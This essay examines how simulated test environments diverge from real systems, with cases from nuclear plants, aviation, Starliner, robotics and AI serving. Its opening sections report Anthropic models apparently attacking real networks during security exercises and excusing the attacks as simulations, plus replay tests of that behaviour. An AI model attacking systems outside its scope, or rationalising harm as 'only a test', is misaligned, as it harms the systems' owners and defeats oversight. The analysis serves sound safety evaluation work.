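Suppose a model judges a test to be fake in 62% of runs, and does harm in half of those runs and no others. Its measured rate of harm is 31%. In comparable real situations, the same model would do harm 1% of the time if it mistook 2% of them for simulations, and 20% of the time if it mistook 40% of them. The test result would be the same in both cases, because a purely simulated test can't measure how often the model mistakes real situations for simulations.

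The calculation also assumes that the judgement leads to the action. A model might instead decide to continue and then produce the judgement as an excuse. The replays suggest that this varies between models. The internal model always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never stopped when Anthropic inserted one that it was simulated, so its judgement evidently affected its actions. Mythos 5 often continued even when it had just written that its target might be real, so its talk of a simulation looks more like an excuse.

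Anthropic suspects that training encouraged this habit. Many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias the models towards assuming that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was fake. The model was right that these were fake, just as American Airlines' pilots were right that full control did no harm in their wake exercise. However, the behaviour became rarer as training went on, so training does not seem to have consistently rewarded it, and Anthropic has found no single cause.

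### Replaying real transcripts

To make its test more realistic, Anthropic built it from the incident transcripts. It gave nine models each transcript up to a point just before a harmful decision and recorded whether they proceeded on the next turn. The table shows how often three of the models did not proceed; some figures are approximate.

| Transcript | Model that produced it | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
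|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did much better than the original models on all three transcripts. Opus 5 did as well as possible on one and as badly as possible on another, so its average score would be a poor guide to how it would behave in a fourth situation. In the simulated exercise, however, the two newer models had nearly equal rates of harm.

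A replay keeps real details of the internet that a simulator's builders might omit or get wrong. But once the model acts differently from the original model, the transcript no longer contains the results of its actions. Anthropic's main replays therefore lasted a single turn, and in longer ones another Claude model invented the results. Open-loop tests of flight software have the same limitation.

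The new model also starts from choices another model made. It may never have reached that position by itself, or it may continue only because the transcript shows it already attacking. So Anthropic does not treat the replays as a reliable forecast of how often the newer models would misbehave. The replays are better suited to comparing models at a single decision, or to checking which piece of information changes that decision.

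The incidents also revealed a scenario that Anthropic's testers had not thought of, a cybersecurity exercise that has no permitted solution and mixes signs of reality with signs of simulation. The company had never tested such an exercise before the summer and has since added one to its pre-release tests.

### Why realism helps the tester and confuses the model

A crude simulation reveals little about real use if the model can detect that it is a simulation. Testers therefore add plausible company names, websites, documents and network traffic. Each improvement also removes a clue that the model could use to tell a real target from a simulated one.

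Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how strong the effect is. For a piece of evidence e,

odds of real after e = odds of real before e × P(e | real) / P(e | simulated)

The last fraction is the probability of the evidence on a real network divided by its probability in a simulation. Suppose a model reads a prompt describing a simulation and starts with odds of 1 to 99 that its target is real. It then sees three independent signs that every real network has. If each sign appears in one simulation in ten, each multiplies the odds by 10, and the probability that the target is real rises from 1% to 91%. If each appears in nine simulations in ten, each multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, and the probability rises to 1.4%.

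In the second case, even a model that reasons perfectly will conclude that it is almost certainly in a simulation. This is the best defence of the models' conduct, and Anthropic made a version of it in July, writing that a realistic-looking target would not by itself be clear evidence that the network was real. The defence explains the models' conduct at the start of the incidents better than their conduct later, because Mythos 5 kept finding new evidence for hours, and fresh copies of it easily identified most of that evidence as real.

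Even if a model has good reason to believe it is in a simulation, that belief alone does not determine what it should do. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% and continued. A 5% chance of attacking strangers' systems is a strong reason to stop when the only benefit is a solved exercise.

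If testers gave the model a reliable sign that distinguishes real systems from simulated ones, it could recognise every test, and its behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. A rule that the model must leave alone every system outside its stated scope avoids this problem, because the model can follow the rule without knowing whether a system is real, and testers can check in a simulation whether it does. In the replays, Opus 4.7 obeyed an explicit prohibition, but Mythos 5 usually needed to be reminded of it immediately before acting.

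## How mismatches are detected and prevented

Fourteen mismatches from nuclear power, transport, spaceflight, robotics and AI came to light in the following ways.

| Case | What differed | Origin | How people found it | Check that could have found it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Bend | The simulated feedwater valves did not leak | Part left out | Inspection after a scram | Replaying an earlier scram |
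| Flight 587 | The exercise disabled the controls and exaggerated the wake | Wrong from the start | Accident investigation | Comparing the exercise with pilots' reports of wakes |
| Boeing 737 simulators | The trim wheel was too easy to turn at high speed | Wrong from the start | Boeing acknowledged it after two crashes | Measuring the force in flight |
| USS John S. McCain | Some sailors had learned on another ship's console | Different beliefs about what a qualification covers | Investigation after a collision | Having newcomers transfer steering on McCain |
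| Ariane 501 | Tests omitted the new trajectory and the real guidance unit | Part left out | Inquiry after the loss | A simulated flight with the real unit |
| Starliner's clock | The joint test ended before the first engine burn | Part left out | The capsule missed the burn | Continuing the test through the burn |
| Starliner's thruster map | The emulator lacked the correct map, as did the software | Part left out | A rerun with the real controller | The same run before launch |
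| ANYmal robot | The simulated motors responded instantly | Part simplified | The robot fell | Comparing predicted and recorded torque |
| Google Play | Some inputs never reached the model in use | Part left out | Comparing logs with training data | The same comparison before launch |
| Language model training | Two engines gave different probabilities | Wrong from the start | Comparing the engines | The same comparison before training |
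| Llama 4 Maverick | The rated model was not the public one | Different beliefs about which model the rating described | LMArena tested the public version | Publishing the exact version with the score |
| Claude's servers | Some requests reached wrongly configured servers | Real system changed | Users complained | Random checks of live requests |
| Kimi on vLLM | The prompt lacked a marker | Part left out | Comparison with Moonshot's API | The same comparison before release |
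| Anthropic's security tests | The machines had internet access that the prompts denied | Different beliefs about the network | Review of transcripts after break-ins | Trying an outside connection |

In eight of these cases, people discovered the difference only after a crash, a collision, a scram, a failed flight, break-ins or complaints. In all of them, the evidence came from the deployed system's records, hardware or users. Often someone already had that evidence. River Bend's operators knew about the leak, and an American Airlines manager had warned that the airline's simulators could mislead pilots.

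The cases differ most in how hard the evidence is to get. Google's engineers could compare a day's logs with the same day's training data, but recording an airliner's most extreme manoeuvres would endanger the test pilots.

### Records of both configurations

As a basic precaution, engineers list everything that can change the behaviour of the test or training environment, and do the same for the system in use. They give each list a version number and store that number with every test score or training record. Before a test or a release, a program compares the two lists, which takes seconds, and somebody has to explain or remove each difference. For a language model, the list would include a checksum of the weights (a short code that changes if the weights do), the prompt template, the sampling settings and the software versions.

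The program should read the settings from the running system, because a requested setting may not have taken effect. In the Kimi case, the request included the option that adds the marker, but vLLM dropped the option before it reached the template.

US nuclear companies keep a database of the design data behind each simulator. According to the NRC's *Follow Up Questions & Answers*, from meetings with the industry in 2003 and 2004, the 1998 simulator standard allows 18 months for the first update and then requires a review of new data once per calendar year. A change to the plant can therefore take many months to reach the database.

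Companies must also keep their test results for at least four years so that inspectors can see whether fidelity is being lost. Some plants could not find their original test records, and NRC staff asked the industry for an affordable way to rebuild the baseline at those plants, according to *Summary of April 5, 2005, Public Meeting with Industry Focus Group* (Birmingham, 2005).

Even a complete archive contains only what people thought to write down. A plant's drawings show where a valve is, but not that it has leaked since 1986. Systems with identical records can also behave differently. For example, one of the faults in Claude's servers appeared only with certain batch sizes.

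### Updating the stand-in when the system changes

Under change control, nobody may alter the real system before deciding whether the training or test environment must change too. At a plant with a simulator, whoever proposes a change also identifies the parts of the simulator it affects. Staff then update those parts and repeat the tests that the change could have invalidated. Retesting accounts for most of the cost.

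Under the nuclear standard, a company may modify the simulator before or after the plant, depending on what crews need to learn. Birmingham records that several companies installed a digital feedwater controller on the simulator first. In either case, the simulator and plant differ until both have been modified, and the NRC expects companies to train crews on the difference during that time.

In an example from the NRC, a company modifies its plant a few weeks before a licensing examination and wants to leave the simulator unchanged until the applicants have finished. This would avoid disrupting the examination, but the applicants would demonstrate their skills on a simulator that no longer matches the plant. The company would need the Commission's approval and a plan to prevent negative training.

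Updates can also introduce errors. In *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facility Evaluation Methodology*, a 1986 study for the NRC, Laughery and Carter could not say how a change to one part of a simulator's software would affect the others. They doubted that a general answer existed, because vendors built their software so differently. When a company moves its simulator to a new computer, the NRC recommends running the same tests before and after the move, since the results should be similar.

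When a new model of an accident disagrees with the old one and no plant data can settle the matter, engineers have to work out the plant's most likely response by detailed analysis. If the old model was wrong, the company must find out what its crews learned from it and retrain them where necessary, because correcting the simulator does not correct the habits they have already acquired on it.

Change control starts when someone reports a change, so it misses gradual wear, which nobody reports. Parts that wear, such as the rubber on a robot's fingertips or the seat of a valve, also need periodic measurement.

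### Deciding which differences to fix first

A thorough comparison of a large simulator with the real system can reveal more differences than anyone can fix at once. One 737 MAX simulator had 180 discrepancy reports.

Gaddy, Pellechi and Colley (1988), in *Evaluation of the potential operational impact of discrepancies between training simulators*, describe a ranking method for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research organisation of the US electricity industry. Raters consider three things about each discrepancy:

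- how critical the affected tasks are
- how obvious the difference would be to the least experienced qualified operator
- whether the plant could recover from an operator's mistake

They then give the discrepancy an impact rating, and consider the training schedule and whether instructors could train around the difference.

Obviousness matters because people can allow for a difference they notice. A missing panel is easy to see, but a simulated valve that shuts too tightly looks normal. The leak at River Bend would probably have ranked high on the first two considerations, since controlling the water level is critical and nothing on the simulator indicated a leak. It would have ranked lower on the third because the crew had ways to restore the level.

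This method can give a fault a high rank before it has caused any trouble, which is harder under the NRC's colour ratings.

Ranking takes the raters' time, and it covers only differences that somebody has already found. An expert who has known about a difference for years may also misjudge how obvious it is.

Training operators to work around a simulator fault is cheaper than repairing it. At the 2005 meeting, some industry representatives argued that a fault in a simulated condition was not important if operators responded properly to what they saw. David Trimble, who headed operator licensing at the NRC, warned against using training as a reason to leave faults uncorrected. His position is stronger when the correct response depends on a detail the simulator lacks. For example, if a valve leaks in the plant but not in the simulator, an operator who correctly expects the flow to stop when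 the simulated valve is shut will be wrong to expect the same in the plant.

### Replaying real events

After a disturbance, staff can check a simulator against what the plant really did:

1. They save the plant's readings, its alarms and the times of the operators' actions.
2. They set the simulator to the conditions from which the event began.
3. They introduce the same failures and actions at the same times.
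4. They compare the readings and alarms, and log each difference as a discrepancy.

In 1986, Laughery and Carter recommended a version of post-event testing that involved rebuilding an event on the simulator with the operators who had been there. They expected those operators to be busy for weeks helping to explain what had happened, and thought they might forget details before anyone rebuilt the event. They advised trying the method to see whether it worked. The American Nuclear Society added post-event testing to its simulator standard in 2009.

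At River Bend, the replays lacked alarm records and feedwater trends. Entergy's reply on steamshovel2002 shows that its repairs also had to include defining "transient" so that staff would know which events to save.

The pass criteria determine which mismatches a replay can detect. Some readings at steady power must agree within 2%. The criteria that the NRC cites for disturbances are looser. Readings must move in the expected direction, and alarms and automatic actions must match the plant's. Suppose the water rises by 30 inches in the plant and by 10 inches in the simulator. Both levels rise, so the simulator passes on direction. It fails only if the extra 20 inches set off an alarm or stopped a pump in the plant. To catch the error in every case, staff also have to compare the size and timing of the changes.

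Severe accidents are so rare that most plants have no recording of one. In that case, Laughery and Carter would use data from a similar plant or a detailed engineering model. They put little trust in operators' opinions about severe events, because few operators have experienced one and their opinions rest largely on guesswork and training. If the operators trained on the simulator being tested, their opinions are not an independent check of it.

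Replays are useful outside nuclear power too, as in the Ariane inquiry and Anthropic's study of its incidents.

### Parity tests

In a parity test, engineers send the same inputs to the stand-in and the deployed system and check that the outputs match within a tolerance set beforehand. This lets them look for mismatches without waiting for an event to reveal them. If the deployed system is available only occasionally, as Starliner's thruster controller was, they can use that time to check the stand-in against it.

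A test can find only the faults that its inputs trigger. Suppose that a serving program converts capital letters to lower case and the training program does not. The two programs would agree on 10,000 lower-case inputs, but the input "photoEditor" would reveal the fault. Engineers can reduce the risk of missing such faults by combining inputs recorded in real use with rare and extreme ones.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one differing answer does not prove a mismatch. A parity test has to compare many answers or the probabilities the models assign to words. Where engineers cannot pair the inputs, they can still compare distributions, as Google did. A parity test shows only whether two systems agree, so it would not have caught the Google outage in which training and serving shared the same faulty value.

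Staff won't deliberately break a pump in a running reactor to check its simulator, so for many failures they compare the simulator with a prediction. When NRC staff tried a scenario-based test in 2005, they took about ten hours per scenario to write down the important readings, alarms and automatic actions they expected, according to Birmingham. At that rate, a company with 50 scenarios would spend about 500 hours writing these predictions before it ran the first scenario.

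Many companies instead had an expert complete a checklist to confirm that the simulator had behaved properly, and they defended this as cost-effective. Scott Halverson, who chaired a group of simulator users, said that scenario tests had found more discrepancies than the older tests of single malfunctions. The NRC staff objected that the checklists were too simple, that companies relied too much on experts' expectations, and that these tests could not find long-standing faults. Both sides may have been right, because an expert who has used a simulator for years can easily spot a new fault but may have come to see the old ones as normal.

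### Staged release

A staged release limits how many people are affected by the differences that even good tests miss. A company sends a small share of its requests, say 1%, to the new configuration and the rest to the old one. It compares the errors and results of the two over the same period, then raises the share in steps, and switches back if the new configuration does worse. Starliner's first flight served a similar purpose. It carried no crew, so the clock fault that prevented it from docking endangered no astronauts.

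The first stage of a gradual release can be too small to reveal much. If a service receives 10,000 requests a day and the first stage handles 1% of them, that is 100 requests a day. A fault that affects one request in 200 has only a 39% chance of appearing among those 100. Some faults also appear only under full load. The company has to pay to run two configurations, the release takes longer, and the first users are still exposed to any faults.

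Monitoring also has to continue after the last stage, because engineers keep changing the system. For example, a routine change made the routing fault in Claude's servers much worse.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a share p of requests reaches a faulty server, and that a tester can recognise the fault from a single answer. The chance of finding at least one faulty answer in n random checks is

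1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 0.5% of checks, the chance of seeing it at least once in 600 independent checks is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. For a fault that appears in a fraction p of checks, a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3/p checks, so a fault ten times as rare needs ten times as many.

A bad answer is usually hard to attribute to a faulty server, because healthy servers also give some bad answers. Suppose that a healthy server answers 10% of requests badly and a faulty one 30%. If 0.5% of requests reach the faulty server, the overall rate of bad answers rises from 10% to 10.1%. The tester can't identify the fault from a single answer and has to detect this rise in the overall rate.

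| What the tester can recognise | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Every faulty answer | 598 |
| Half of the faulty answers | 1,197 |
| Only the rise in the failure rate from 10% to 10.1% | About 980,000 |

The last row is calculated for a 5% chance of a false alarm and a tester who knows the healthy failure rate exactly. If the tester has to measure that rate too, each of the two samples needs almost two million checks.

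False alarms are also a problem for the simpler method. If the tester wrongly flags 1% of healthy answers, 600 checks will produce about six false flags and three true ones, so somebody has to investigate each flag.

The formula holds only if the checks are independent. If a service keeps each user on the same server, 600 requests from 20 test accounts count as only 20 independent checks of the routing, and the chance of reaching the faulty server falls to about 10%.

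A tester who knows how the system works can do much better than random sampling. If one of 200 servers is faulty and always gives a recognisable error, checking each server once will find it. A parity test can make faults recognisable. If the engines are deterministic, the tester can send the same request to a suspect server and a trusted one, and even one difference is evidence of a fault.

### Trying what should be impossible

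Some assumptions are easy to test directly. If a test environment is supposed to have no internet access, a tester can set up an outside server, try to contact it from the test machine, and stop the exercise if the attempt succeeds. This takes minutes and could have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's security tests before any model ran.

To check that a network is sealed, a tester must try to connect to the internet from the machine the model will use, with the same permissions the model will have. The tester should try several routes, because a machine that cannot open web pages may still be able to look up internet addresses or download software packages. The tester also needs to make one connection that should work, since otherwise a broken test program looks just like a sealed network. Because configurations change, a program should repeat these attempts before each run and during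 long ones.

Engineers can treat other beliefs the same way, such as the Ariane team's belief that a number would stay in range, or the assumption in River Bend's simulator that closed valves did not leak. But people test only the assumptions they know they are making, and the most dangerous ones may seem too obvious to write down. Newcomers and outside reviewers can help because they have to ask about things the team takes for granted.

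### How much fidelity is enough

All these checks cost money, so it matters how closely a stand-in needs to match the real system. Laughery and Carter concluded from earlier research that people can often transfer skills well from a low-fidelity simulator to the real equipment. Minsk and colleagues add that assuming otherwise can make simulators unnecessarily expensive. The experts in their study considered a simulator of any kind highly important for learning nearly half of the tasks and knowledge in NRC inspectors' and examiners' jobs, and unimportant for nearly a third.

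Industry representatives made a similar case to the NRC in 2005. James Davis of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, said that simulator faults had very rarely affected what operators did in a real plant. Dennis Koutouzis of the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations suspected that inadequate training caused more mistakes than inaccurate simulators did. Trimble answered with examples from real events. Simulators had wrongly reproduced swings in the water level, the closing times of steam valves and the heat a reactor gives off after shutdown. Davis may have been right about the known cases, but a company will find few such cases if it does not replay its events on the simulator.

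A single missing detail also mattered in other fields. Examples are the realistic motors in ANYmal's simulator, the marker in Kimi's prompt and the thruster map in Starliner's emulator.

Much of the disagreement disappears once training and testing are considered separately. Laughery and Carter judge a training simulator by how much practice on the real equipment it saves. If learners need 10 attempts on the real controls instead of 20, even a crude simulator is useful, and those 10 attempts can correct what it got wrong. A licensing examination isn't followed by practice that could correct the simulator's errors. The operator has to be able to run the plant the first time, so performance in the simulator must predict performance in the plant. Benchmark scores and rocket qualification tests must also predict real performance.

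Training sometimes lacks a later stage too, because the first severe accident operators face may be a real one. Laughery and Carter cite a 1949 paper on learning which suggests that a poor simulator can be worse than none, depending on how it differs from the plant.

They therefore proposed accepting or rejecting a simulator one task at a time. A simulator that misrepresents one accident could still be used for others. For each task, experienced operators and engineers would choose up to ten displays that matter most, and staff would compare those with the best available data. This concentrates fidelity on what the task requires, but the experts may leave out a display that turns out to matter. Robot engineers can also vary a simulator's properties, a method called domain randomisation, which makes an exact match on those properties less important.

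Nobody has a firm figure for how much a simulator may differ from the plant it represents. Laughery and Carter allowed a 20% difference between operators' performance in the simulator and in the plant. They based this on a psychological finding that people can reliably distinguish only about five to nine levels of many things, including the quality of a performance; five levels correspond to steps of 20%. They called this criterion lax but thought their limits for the displays were probably stricter than necessary, and said that justifying any limits properly would take several years of research.

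### Who should own the comparison

When a contractor builds the test environment, the organisation that will rely on the results should be responsible for comparing that environment with the deployed system. It knows the deployed system, which the contractor may never see, and it decides what to do with a passing score. US nuclear regulations (eCFR) take this approach, making the company that holds a plant's licence responsible for testing the simulator. When companies asked whether Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff would determine if a model was correct, the NRC replied that this was the company's job. NRC inspectors audit the work, and a later inspection procedure includes the company's testing and maintenance of the simulator among its objectives.

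The owner doesn't need to do all the work. Laughery and Carter expected that few utilities would have all the necessary experts on their staff. They also saw that vendors' secrecy about their software made faults harder to judge, because an owner whose simulator handled one accident incorrectly could not tell whether the error was in software for that accident alone or in software that other accidents share. They wanted vendors to identify which parts of the software were specific to each accident. A contract can require this, along with a full configuration record, notice of every change, and access for the owner to run tests.

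Anthropic should have been responsible for checking that the prompts in its security tests matched the network, because it wrote the prompts and relied on the network to contain its models. Irregular's engineers could have carried out the check, since Irregular owned the environment and was probably better placed to inspect the network. One named person at Anthropic should have had to confirm the result before the first run, because otherwise each company could assume that the other had checked.
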